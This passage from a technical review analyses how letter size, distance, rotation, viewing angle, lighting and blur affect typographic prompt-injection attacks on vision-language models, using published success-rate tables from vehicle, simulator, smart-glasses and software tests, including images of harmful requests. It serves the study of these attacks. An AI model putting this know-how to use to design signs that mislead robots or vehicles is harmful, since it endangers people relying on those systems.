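Contributors to SCAM marked how much of each photograph the sticky note covered. Westerhoff and colleagues report a strong correlation between this area and accuracy across 99 contrastive models, which chose the written word over the object more often when the note covered more of the image.

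In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, a square note that covers 1% of the area is about 51 pixels wide, so each letter of a five-letter word gets roughly 10 pixels. Many contrastive models shrink the image to 224 pixels wide, which leaves each letter 4 to 5 pixels. If the note covers 4% of the image, each letter gets about 9 pixels after the same reduction. The range between a small note and a moderately large one therefore includes the sizes at which text became readable in the digital tests.

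The SCAM trend is a correlation. The dataset doesn't show the same object with both a small and a large note, so pictures with large notes may also differ in their objects, their words or how close the camera was. Note area is also only a rough guide to letter height, because a short word leaves room for bigger letters than "no left turn" does.

Ling and colleagues deliberately varied the size, first in their two simulators. They set the object carrying the instruction, such as a paper bag, to cover 13%, 9%, 5% or 3% of the image, so the text itself covered less. The attack success rates were as follows.

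| Model | City, 13% | 9% | 5% | 3% | Interior, 13% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 92 | 84 | 8 | 98 | 98 | 73 | 38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 | 98 | 72 | 4 | 98 | 98 | 69 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 88 | 31 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro (002) | 98 | 68 | 22 | 0 | 98 | 98 | 39 | 13 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 88 | 28 | 8 | 0 | 98 | 98 | 36 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 91 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 93 | 69 | 17 | 0 |

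The paper calls the attack robust to changes in size and reports high success in most cases when the object covers more than 5% of the image. This is a fair description of the results for the two OpenAI models, and for most models in the interior scenes at 9%. It doesn't fit the city scenes, where the attack's success rate at 9% falls to 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% for Llama 3.2, 28% for Gemini 1 Flash and 68% for Gemini 1 Pro. Only two of the six models keep their original rate there. At 5%, only the OpenAI models stay above 50% in either simulator.

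In the city, Llama's rate falls by 67 points when the object shrinks from 13% to 9%, although the lettering becomes only 17% shorter if it shrinks in proportion. The letters were probably already close to the limit of what these models could read. Ten volunteers had less trouble, rating the text 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 at 9% and 4 at 5%, where every attack on Claude in the city failed.

The table's indoor and street results can't be compared to determine which setting is more dangerous. The simulators used different objects to carry the text, so the same percentage may mean different letter heights. The tasks may also differ. The city starting rates almost exactly match the question-answering results from the main experiment, but Claude's 98% in the interiors is higher than its main result on any interior task (56% to 86%).

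For the physical version, they placed the sign 1 to 5 metres from the camera on their ground vehicle.

| Model | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 82% | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 96% | 77% | 69% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 98% | 89% | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1 Pro (002) | 96% | 96% | 85% | 53% | 31% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 92% | 89% | 76% | 59% | 17% |
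| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 67% | 50% | 36% | 5% |

The attack success rate falls for every model, from 81–99% at 1 metre to 5–36% at 5 metres. By the pinhole formula, the letters lose half their height in the image between 1 and 2 metres, but the average success rate falls only from 93% to 90%. Between 4 and 5 metres they lose only a fifth of their height, yet the average falls from 60% to 23%. Much as in the digital sweeps, letter size has little effect on success while the letters are large and a strong effect once they are small.

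The fall is more gradual than Mistral's jump between 6 and 8 pixels. One would expect this from a moving vehicle, because focus, shake and the sign's position vary from frame to frame, so only some frames at 4 metres would be sharp enough to read.

These distances apply only to one camera and one sign. The paper gives neither the height of the letters nor the focal length, so readers cannot convert 5 metres into pixels. A sign twice as large should produce the same curve over twice the distance, reaching 10 metres instead of 5. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the resolution of the vehicle's camera may affect the results.

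The study has no baseline without a sign, but the distance test partly makes up for this. If a model often produced the target word without a sign, its success rate would stay high even when the sign was too far away to read. At 5 metres, Llama's rate is 5% and Gemini 1 Flash's is 17%, so their rates without a sign are very unlikely to be much higher. The sign must therefore account for most of their success at close range. For GPT-4o, the same reasoning only limits the rate without a sign to about 36%.

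### Letters and patches

For encoders that work on patches, a letter's size relative to a patch might matter as much as its size in pixels. The earlier SCAM comparison supports this, since encoders with smaller patches tended to be easier to fool. But most of the models in it differ in more than patch size. The ones with 14-pixel patches (L, H, g and bigG) are also larger networks with more layers, so if one of them does worse than ViT-B-32, the reason could be its patch size or its network size.

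ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 are the only closely matched pair, because both are "base" networks trained on the same images. At an input width of 224 pixels, ViT-B-32 splits the image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while ViT-B-16 splits it into 196 patches of 16 by 16. In the published comparison, which used the LAION-2B training set, ViT-B-16 was 5.5 points less accurate on handwritten notes. The match isn't perfect, since processing four times as many patches takes more computation per image and usually makes a model more capable.

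The full SCAM results include the same two designs trained on five other datasets, which is useful because a single pair could differ by chance. The table shows how much handwriting lowers accuracy in each case.

| Training data | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | Extra loss with smaller patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35.7 points | 57.9 points | 22.2 points |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 20.2 | 40.0 | 19.8 |
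| MetaCLIP, full set | 18.5 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| DataComp XL | 19.6 | 30.8 | 11.2 |
| LAION-2B | 23.8 | 29.6 | 5.8 |
| LAION-400M | 33.2 | 29.8 | −3.4 |

Smaller patches are associated with a larger loss in five of the six pairs, and the pair in the published comparison shows the smallest of those five effects. The LAION-400M pair shows the opposite, for no obvious reason. The evidence for a patch effect is stronger than the published comparison suggests, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the training data.

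In the SCAM results, enlarging the input image while keeping the patch size fixed doesn't consistently lower accuracy under attack, as it should if smaller patches hurt only because each letter covers more of them. Westerhoff and colleagues tested the same SigLIP design with 16-pixel patches at four input widths. Its accuracy under attack was 81.4% at 224 pixels, 81.0% at 256, 84.2% at 384 and 85.7% at 512. In CLIPA, another CLIP-type family, going from 224 to 336 pixels lowers accuracy by about 4 points in each of the two largest models and raises it by 2 in the smaller one. OpenAI's own model got worse with the larger input, as described earlier.

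One explanation is that most SCAM notes are already readable at 224 pixels, so extra pixels wouldn't make the word any easier to read but might give the model a better view of the object. Higher resolution would then matter mainly for small or distant notes. SCAM's area labels would make it possible to test this by comparing the models only on photographs with the smallest notes.

### More pixels in newer models

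Current services pass far more detail to their models than older ones did. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured how small text can be and still be readable by seven current models from four companies. Each image shows a random five-character code in black on a small white label against a plain grey background, with a red ring around the label to mark its location. The capitals range from 4 to 128 pixels in height. Vohra and Xu define the readable size as the capital height at which a model reads half the codes without error.

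They repeated the test on four image sizes because services often shrink large images before the model sees them. Recent Claude models receive at most 2,576 pixels on the long side, while earlier ones received at most 1,568. Gemini has a setting that controls the level of detail. OpenAI's default setting for the two models tested keeps images at full size but rejects very large ones. The table gives the readable text size in pixels of the original image, with a column for each image width.

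| Model and setting | 1,024 px | 2,048 px | 4,096 px | 8,000 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, current limit | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, older limit | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, current limit | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
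| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the smallest image, which reaches the models with little or no loss of detail, they all need letters about 4 to 5.5 pixels tall. This agrees reasonably well with the attack tests, where compliance rose sharply at font sizes of 8 to 10 pixels, whose capitals are about 6 to 7 pixels tall. On the largest images, the letters must be taller because the service discards detail before the model can use it.

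The two Claude settings directly test that explanation. On the largest image, the current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one, so the readable size should fall by the same factor. Vohra and Xu measured 1.78 for Sonnet and 1.73 for Haiku. On the 4,096-pixel image, the factor was only about 1.55 for both models, so shrinking the image explains most of the difference there, but perhaps not all.

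The pinhole formula converts these sizes into distances. Through a camera with a 90° field of view, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read the 5 cm letter at up to about 6 metres with a frame 1,024 pixels wide, 12 metres at 2,048 pixels, 16 at 4,096 and 17 at 8,000. Under the older limit, the maximum distance would not get much beyond 10 metres at any camera resolution. An encoder with a 336-pixel input that needed the same 4.3 pixels per letter would fail beyond about 2 metres.

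Real distances will be shorter, because a computer-drawn code has perfectly sharp edges and a lens blurs the edges of a photographed letter. The comparison between settings should be more reliable than the distances themselves. The comparison also suggests that a newer model with a higher input limit can read a sign from farther away only if the camera supplies the extra pixels, so the higher limit changes very little on a robot with a 640-pixel camera.

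The threshold for being misled by a sign could be higher or lower than the threshold for reading a random code. A sign might work at a smaller size, because a model can guess "taxi" from two clear letters and the general shape of the word but has to see every character of a random code. But it might need to be larger, because a street sign has no red ring around it like the one marking the code in the reading test. None of the attack studies that varied text size or distance included the models in this test, so it is unknown how far away a sign can still mislead them.

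A distance test that sends only whole frames could miss attacks that work when a system zooms in. When Vohra and Xu sent large photographs as an overview and up to nine separate tiles, accuracy on questions about small objects rose by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. Each tile keeps detail that the service would have discarded from the full photograph, so tiling would also keep detail in a misleading sign in the background.

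## Viewing angle and rotation

Rotation turns the text within the image plane, so the words slope but the letters keep their size and shape. The viewing angle is the angle between the camera's line of sight and the perpendicular to the text's surface. It is 0° when the sign faces the camera directly and 90° when the sign is edge-on. The letters appear narrower as the viewing angle increases.

### How the viewing angle changes the letters

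Take a sign of width W and height H whose centre is at distance D, and turn it by an angle θ about a vertical axis. Its edges now lie (W/2) cos θ to the left and right of the line of sight. One edge is (W/2) sin θ nearer to the camera than the centre, and the other is the same amount farther away. Applying the pinhole formula to each edge gives the width of the sign in the image:

w = (f × W × cos θ / D) ÷ (1 − (W sin θ / 2D)²)

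If the sign is small compared with its distance, the second bracket is close to 1 and the formula reduces to

w ≈ f × W × cos θ / D

The height at the centre is still f × H / D, so only the width shrinks, which is called foreshortening. The text keeps 94% of its width at 20°, 71% at 45°, 50% at 60° and 26% at 75°. A letter that is 24 pixels tall and 16 wide from the front becomes 24 tall and 8 wide at 60°. If the camera looks steeply up or down at the sign, the height shrinks instead.

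A close camera also adds perspective distortion, because the near edge of the sign looks bigger than the far edge. On a 30 cm wide sheet viewed at 60°, letters at the near edge appear about 30% taller than those at the far edge from 1 metre away, but only 5% taller from 5 metres. The width ratio is the square of the height ratio, so at 1 metre the near letters also appear almost 70% wider. The far end of a line can therefore become unreadable while the near end is still clear.

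### Crooked text

Ling and colleagues rotated the text by 10°, 20° and 45° in their two simulators. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | City, 0° | 10° | 20° | 45° | Interior, 0° | 10° | 20° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 72 | 68 | 43 | 98 | 98 | 73 | 65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 | 98 | 84 | 54 | 98 | 98 | 62 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 68 | 68 | 36 | 98 | 75 | 75 | 40 |
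| Gemini 1 Pro (002) | 98 | 82 | 74 | 61 | 98 | 77 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 88 | 74 | 70 | 39 | 98 | 85 | 51 | 45 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 91 | 78 | 82 | 48 | 93 | 65 | 65 | 34 |

At a 45° rotation, the attack's average success rate is about half its upright value in both simulators. The paper describes the attack as robust to rotations within 20°. That is fair for Claude in the city simulator, but in the indoor simulator the success rate against Gemini 1 Flash falls from 98% to 51% over the same range. In four of the twelve combinations of model and simulator, the success rate drops by at least 20 percentage points at only 10°.

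Volunteers rated the text's readability 5 out of 5 at every rotation, including 45°. Ling and colleagues therefore blame the models' handling of rotated text, which is plausible because rotation doesn't change the size of the letters. The evidence on rotation comes only from simulation, since the vehicle experiments varied the viewing angle but not the rotation, although the paper's introduction lists text rotation among the real-world conditions that the attack withstood.

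Balakrishnan and colleagues rotated their 20-pixel images of harmful requests by 30° and 90°.

| Model | Upright | 30° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.5% | 37.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 43.4% | 24.9% | 18.2% |

The paper describes GPT-4o and Claude as "less affected" than the other two models. For Claude, this is true in percentage points but not in relative terms. At 30°, Claude's rate falls by 10 points, from 18.0% to 8.3%, while Mistral's falls by 37 points. Relative to their starting rates, Claude's drop is slightly larger, at 54% compared with Mistral's 49%. With 1,000 requests in each condition, Claude's drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

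GPT-4o is harder to judge because repeating the upright test changed its attack success rate by nearly 2 points. A small drop from 6% could not be distinguished from that noise, although a halving would probably have shown. In addition, about two-thirds of the successes on upright images came from a group of 125 of the 1,000 requests, so the flat result is weak evidence about the other 875.

Attack success on Claude and Mistral falls by about as much at 90° as at 30°. To turn a square image by 30°, a program has to either crop the corners or enlarge the canvas, which can cut off text or reduce its resolution. A 90° turn requires neither, so the orientation of the letters is probably the main cause of the drop.

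The same study used JinaCLIP, a contrastive model, to measure the distance between each image's features and those of the same request as typed text. This distance tracks attack success closely across font sizes but underestimates the effect of rotation. A 30° rotation raised it from 1.110 to 1.150, less than a moderate blur, which raised it to 1.162. Yet attacks on Mistral succeeded only 37.7% of the time with the rotation, compared with 73.5% with the blur.

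Models show the same weakness in ordinary reading tests. In *Seeing Straight*, Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025) rotated 50 scanned forms in 30° steps around the full circle and had models transcribe them. GPT-4o's word-error score (lower is better) rose from 38 on upright forms to 80 on rotated ones, Qwen2.5-VL's from 32 to 64, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 35 to 54. When software straightened the pages first, GPT-4o returned to 38 and the other two to 33, so rotation had caused nearly all of the loss.

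GPT-4o's steady attack rate is therefore poor evidence that it reads rotated text well. The two results can both be right, because the attack images contained a single request in clean black type, whereas scanned forms are crowded and noisy. The form results also combine twelve orientations, some of them upside down, so they don't show how much a 30° tilt alone reduces accuracy. Losses were smaller on receipts that Goswami and colleagues rotated only by multiples of 90°. GPT-4o's share of correctly extracted fields fell from 36% to 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed at about 70%.

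Most models were also bad at judging how far a page had been rotated. GPT-4o picked the correct one of the twelve angles for 34% of the English forms and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 22%, compared with 8% for guessing. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports that models also fail to predict how text would read after a half-turn, and that this is not simply a failure to recognise rotated images. Reading rotated text and reasoning about its rotation seem to be partly separate skills, so a model that does badly at the second may still read the words.

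### Signs seen from the side

Ling and colleagues tested viewing angles of 0°, 20°, 45° and 60°, both in simulation and with their ground vehicle's camera. Turning the real sign by 20° barely changed the average success rate, which stayed at about 91%. The table gives the success rates at 45° and 60°, in per cent.

| Model | City, 45° | Interior, 45° | Vehicle, 45° | City, 60° | Interior, 60° | Vehicle, 60° |
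|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 88 | 69 | 61 | 76 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 | 85 | 78 | 57 | 75 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 | 65 | 70 | 18 | 32 | 31 |
| Gemini 1 Pro (002) | 71 | 73 | 71 | 52 | 65 | 9 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 63 | 72 | 82 | 52 | 63 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 36 | 52 | 53 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

At 45°, the real attacks succeed 53% to 82% of the time. Their average of about 70% is close to the average in the simulated interiors and well above that in the simulated city, so simulation doesn't exaggerate success at every angle. At 60°, the real attacks succeed only 3% to 31% of the time, compared with 5% to 76% in simulation. The average at this angle is 15% on the real vehicle, 41% in the simulated city and 54% in the simulated interiors.

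Four models account for nearly all of that gap. The OpenAI and Gemini models score 52% to 76% in simulation at 60° and 9% to 18% on the vehicle. Claude's real-world rate almost exactly matches its rate in the interiors, and Llama does badly in every setting.

In the real-world tests, the attack remains effective at 20° and, with some loss, at 45°, but about six out of seven attacks fail at 60°. The paper's claim that the attack "remains highly robust to variations in viewpoint" therefore doesn't hold at 60°.

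Foreshortening alone doesn't seem to explain such a steep fall. Doubling the distance halves both the apparent height and width of the letters, which should be worse than halving only the width, as a 60° angle does. But when the sign moved from 2 to 4 metres in the distance test, average success fell only from 90% to 60%. The success rates at 0° in the angle test are about as high as those at 1 or 2 metres, so the sign was probably not much farther away than that. Volunteers also rated the text 3 out of 5 at both 4 metres and 60°, yet the models were four times as likely to follow it at 4 metres.

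Something else must therefore have made the real sign harder to read from the side, something a simulator could easily leave out. Paper and plastic reflect more light at steep angles, so glare from a window or lamp can wash out part of a word. A real paper bag bulges and creases, which hides some letters and squeezes others. The edges of a 30 cm sheet at 60° are also 26 cm apart in depth, and a camera at close range may not get both in focus. Foreshortening also packs the strokes of each letter closer together, so sensor noise and compression can merge them more easily.

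The experiment doesn't separate these causes. A first test could use a second sign with letters printed twice as wide, photographed at 60°, where they would appear normally proportioned. If the attack's success recovered, narrow letters would be the main problem. If it didn't, glare, creases or focus would be more likely.

The 60° results also lower the upper bound on how often the models give the target word without a sign. For GPT-4o, the bound falls from 36% in the distance test to about 12%, and for Gemini 1 Pro from 31% to 9%. The printed sign must therefore have caused most of the successful attacks on these two models when it was viewed from the front.

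An independent test with smart glasses found a milder effect at 45°. Li and colleagues compared frontal and 45° photographs of printed instructions on twelve models, several of them newer than those in the vehicle test. The average attack success rate fell from 22% to 19%. It fell from 61% to 52% on Qwen3-VL 235B, from 37% to 29% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 6% to 2% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Attacks succeeded less often from the side against eleven of the twelve models. The exception was Llama 3.2 11B, where the success rate rose from 4.5% to 8.9%. Most of the published rates fit totals of 112 frontal and 56 oblique photographs. If those totals are right, Llama's apparent doubling comes from five successes in each group. On average, the success rate fell by 16% of its frontal value, compared with 23% on the vehicle, so the two studies roughly agree on the effect of a 45° angle even though their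 frontal rates are very different. Li and colleagues didn't test steeper angles, where the success rate on the vehicle drops sharply.

Burbano and colleagues also claim that their signs work across viewpoints. But in their robot photographs, the sign's position changed together with the lighting, so the success rates can't show how much the angle mattered.

### Curved, folded and tilted pages

Each letter of a word on a curved surface has a different viewing angle. If a cylinder faces the camera, a letter φ degrees around from the middle has a viewing angle of about φ and appears cos φ times as wide as it would head-on. On a mug with a radius of 4 cm, a centered word 8.4 cm long reaches 60° on each side, so its first and last letters look half as wide as the ones in the middle.

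The evidence on how models handle such shapes comes from document reading, not from attacks. *DocPTBench* (2025) compares original pages, photographs of them, and the same photographs flattened by software. For olmOCR2, a specialised document reader, one error score rose from 16.1 on the originals to 27.8 on the photographs, then fell to 17.5 after flattening. Distorted geometry therefore explains nearly 90% of the increase on that measure. Another error score rose from 26.7 to 44.6 and fell only to 37.2 after flattening, so light, blur or the flattening itself must also matter. A system that flattens images before reading them would also make a misleading label on a curved surface easier to read.

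For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed 1,355 pages and captured each one under five conditions. The "warping" condition includes folded, rolled and crumpled paper, and "skew" covers tilted cameras and rotated pages. These are the scores for some of the models, out of 100, combining text, tables and formulas.

| Model | Scanned | Warped | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.5 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
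| Qwen3-VL 235B | 89.4 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.6 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.6 | 66.5 | 61.3 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.7 | 59.3 | 38.0 |

When the page is tilted or crumpled, Gemini 3 Pro loses almost nothing, Qwen3-VL loses under 3 points, and GPT-5.2 loses 8 to 9 points. PP-StructureV3, a traditional system that analyses the layout in separate steps, loses more than half its score on skewed pages. Ling and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier at 60°, so a newer general model might well follow a sign at angles where the older ones failed.

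The benchmark's photos are probably easier to read than text on a street. Cui and colleagues checked the images that every model in a test group failed on and retook the unreadable ones, which would remove some of the steepest or blurriest shots. They also corrected accidental turns of 90° and 180°. A page photographed for reading usually fills the frame, so its letters can lose half their width and still be larger than those on a distant sign. The benchmark's single skew score mixes rotation with viewing angle and doesn't show where performance starts to fall. Cui and colleagues work at Baidu, which also makes the top-scoring model, PaddleOCR-VL.

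## Lighting, blur and camera quality

Glare and poor focus may help explain why attack success fell steeply at a 60° viewing angle. They can also make a word unreadable even when it is large and directly faces the camera, as can darkness, camera shake and heavy compression.

### What happens to the strokes

A letter is visible because ink and paper differ in brightness. A common measure of this contrast is

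C = (L_paper − L_ink) / (L_paper + L_ink)

If the paper reflects 80% of the light and the ink 5%, the contrast C (the difference in brightness divided by the sum) is 0.88. Dimming the light reduces both brightnesses by the same factor, so C stays the same. But the sensor collects fewer photons, and a count of N photons varies randomly by about √N. With a hundredth of the light, the image is therefore ten times as noisy relative to its brightness.

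Glare adds the same amount of light to ink and paper. If it adds as much as the paper itself reflects, the contrast C falls from 0.88 to 0.31. Overexposure can erase a word completely, because ink and paper look equally white once both reach the sensor's maximum value.

In dim light, a camera often keeps its shutter open longer, which increases motion blur. If the camera turns at ω radians per second during an exposure of t seconds, the image slides by about f × ω × t pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With the 960-pixel focal length used earlier, a camera turning at 20° per second smears the text over about 11 pixels in 1/30 of a second, but over less than 1 pixel in 1/500. The smear is the same length at every distance, but distant letters are smaller in the image, so camera shake makes distant text the hardest to read.

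Poor focus spreads each edge in all directions. Software usually imitates it with a Gaussian blur, whose strength σ is given in pixels. The blur multiplies the contrast of strokes that repeat every P pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/P²). Strokes 8 pixels apart keep 29% of their contrast at σ = 2 and less than 0.1% at σ = 5, so a blur 2.5 times as strong can make faint strokes disappear.

JPEG, the usual compressed photo format, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the finest patterns in each block imprecisely or not at all. A letter 8 pixels tall may fit inside one block, so few of its features are coarse enough to survive compression.

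Shrinking a photograph reduces noise but doesn't undo blur. When software shrinks a photograph from 4,032 pixels wide to 512 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 62 original ones, which cuts random noise roughly eightfold. Blur shrinks along with the letters, so it hides as much of them as before. Noise should therefore affect typographic attacks less than blur does.

### Day, dusk and night

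Ling and colleagues repeated their ground-vehicle trials at 11 am, 6 pm and 9 pm. These are the attack success rates.

| Model | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 1 Pro (002) | 98% | 93% | 91% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61% | 62% | 55% |

The average rate falls from 91% by day to 89% at dusk and 86% at night. Night rates range from 55% to 97%, but darkness explains little of Llama's 55%, because its daytime rate was only 61%. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 8 points higher at dusk than by day, so a difference of a few points for a single model could easily be chance. Still, all six models have a lower rate at night than by day, which suggests a small real effect.

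Darkness affected how well volunteers could read the text more than it affected the models. Volunteers rated its readability 5 out of 5 by day and 3 at night. They also gave a 3 to the sign at 60°, where most attacks failed.

The three times of day are only a rough guide to light level, and the paper doesn't report illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, measured in lux. The light at 6 pm depends on the season and the weather, and a street lamp near the sign can make 9 pm brighter than an unlit corridor. Automatic exposure also reduces the differences in brightness between images by lengthening the exposure or amplifying the signal. The results show that these models could follow a sign at that place at 9 pm, but not the minimum light they needed.

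A better test would measure the lux at the sign, fix the camera settings and dim the light until the attack failed. Repeating the test with automatic exposure would show how much the camera compensates for the dimmer light.

Li and colleagues used photographs from smart glasses to compare bright and dim indoor settings. Across twelve models, the average attack success rate fell from 22.5% in bright settings to 19.7% in dim ones. The rate fell for nine models and rose for three. The largest drop was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 48.2% to 39.3%.

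The published rates are consistent with 56 photographs in each setting, so that drop amounts to five photographs and each of the three increases to one or two. For nine of the twelve models, the successes in the two settings add up to the total for frontal photographs in the same study. The lighting comparison therefore probably used only frontal views, and the results may not apply to dim light combined with a steep angle.

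The two studies used different models, cameras and definitions of success, but both found that attack success fell only modestly in dimmer light. It could still drop sharply in deeper darkness.

Burbano and colleagues pooled their photographs in good and poor light, so their results don't show what the light contributed.

### Blur on the road and in software

To test blur, Ling and colleagues drove the vehicle over a smooth indoor floor, a brick and stone road, and uneven grass. The camera shook more on rougher ground.

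| Model | Smooth floor (clear) | Brick and stone (moderate) | Grass (blurry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 81% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 75% | 39% |
| Gemini 1 Pro (002) | 99% | 82% | 55% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 95% | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 67% | 64% | 25% |

The average success rate falls from about 92% on the smooth floor to 77% on brick and stone and 41% on grass, which is less than half the smooth-floor rate but still high enough to matter. No model comes close to 80% on grass, although the paper says that the attack can cope with varying degrees of blur, and its introduction claims over 80% success under conditions that include motion blur.

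The clear pictures were also taken indoors and the other two sets outdoors, so the background and light changed along with the shaking. The paper doesn't give the amount of blur in pixels either. Shaking is the most likely main cause of the drop, since volunteers rated the text on grass only 2 out of 5, but the change of scene could have caused some of it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided this problem by degrading the same digital images in software. They applied noise, a moderate blur (σ = 2) and a heavy blur (σ = 5) to their 20-pixel text, and also tested a combination of blur, noise and low contrast.

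| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Combined | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |

Noise and moderate blur have little effect. The largest drop from either is 5 points, for Qwen under moderate blur, and Qwen's rate varied by nearly that much between runs of the unchanged condition. Heavy blur cuts Claude's rate from 18.0% to 0.7% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 26.7%.

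That jump fits the contrast formula. Strokes in 20-pixel sans-serif text are often about 8 pixels apart or closer, so moderate blur leaves them faint and heavy blur should erase them. The labels "moderate" and "heavy" apply only to text of this size, because the heavy blur would degrade letters 2.5 times as large no more than the moderate blur degraded these.

Oddly, a quarter of the attacks on Mistral and Qwen still succeeded under heavy blur. The models might recover some requests from the lengths and outlines of words, or the software might have applied a weaker blur than σ = 5 implies. The judge might also have counted as successes some answers that didn't depend on reading the request. Qwen's rate under heavy blur (25.2%) is close to its rate with 6-pixel text (23.9%), which would be consistent with a minimum rate produced by such answers. A blank or deliberately unreadable image would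 have tested this, but the published conditions don't include one.

The combined condition did less damage than heavy blur to every model except GPT-4o, for which the two were nearly equal. The paper doesn't include the strength of the blur in the combination. Adding noise and low contrast to a heavy blur shouldn't make text easier to read, so the combination probably used a weaker blur.

Three changes together cut the attack success rate against Mistral from 74.5% to 44.6%, though each barely affects it alone if the combined test used the moderate blur. This is probably because blur and low contrast reduce the difference between ink and paper until ordinary noise can hide it. Tests of noise or blur alone may therefore underestimate how much real dim light weakens an attack.

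In both the vehicle trials and the software tests, strong blur was far more damaging than dim light or noise. But this compares only the worst conditions each study tried, and their scales aren't matched. Enough darkness would hide any sign that doesn't produce its own light. The trials also didn't include driving over grass at night, when camera shake during a long exposure would have increased the blur.

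Even the moderate road surface reduced success by about 15 points, unlike the moderate software blur. One reason may be that software blurs every image equally, while the vehicle's frames vary in sharpness, so a few badly blurred ones could lower the average.

In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) found that blur had a smaller effect in virtual rooms and streets. They placed objects carrying instructions in the scenes, moved a camera around and added synthetic motion blur. The attack succeeded 55.4% to 56.6% of the time with blur. Without it, the averages for different models and camera routes ranged from 57.5% to 66.5%. Their criterion for success was stricter than in the vehicle trials, because a model that merely reported the text didn't count as misled.

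They also tested real scenes, where attacks succeeded least often outdoors on average. They suggest uncontrolled light and more complex surroundings as likely causes but didn't test either. For GPT-4o mini, however, attacks succeeded less often in the office (46.5%) than in the outdoor neighbourhood (50.3%). The 216 real frames include copies altered by software in five ways, such as blurring and brightening them together. The results pool all the frames, so they can't show which alterations affected the success rate.

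### Glare, weather and the camera itself

Evidence on glare comes from outside this field. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) tested the effect of aiming pulsed light at a driving camera as it filmed a speed-limit sign, with no misleading text or vision-language model involved. The median brightness of the sign's area in the image roughly doubled, but glare and lens flare made the sign harder to see. Average brightness is therefore a poor substitute for measuring contrast.

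Backlighting, where the light comes from behind the sign, seems to be untested too. It could make a paper sign look like a dark shape against a bright sky, or make thin paper glow and improve the contrast.

No typographic-attack test seems to isolate rain or fog either. Burbano and colleagues conclude that their attacks generalise across weather, but their main results give no separate rates for different weather. The claim may rest on their driving images, which come from nuScenes, a public dataset that includes rainy drives. Fog would lower contrast more at greater distances, while drops on the lens would distort or hide parts of the image at any distance.

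Tests of projected text also seem to be missing, although *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) covers light-based attacks on vision-language models. Unlike printed text, projected text would be clearest in the dark and fade as the room got brighter.

*Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) tests a robot model against blur, noise, brightness changes and misleading text, but applies each attack separately. It therefore shows how each one affects the robot, but not whether blur makes the misleading text less effective.

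None of the vehicle, smart-glasses or software tests varied compression or photographed the same sign with both a good and a poor camera. SCAM used nine phones, but its photographs can't be used to compare cameras because the contributors photographed different scenes. A useful experiment would be to save one sharp photograph of a sign at several resolutions and compression levels, then send every copy to the same model. This would keep the scene the same and need no new attack text.

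### Several chances to read

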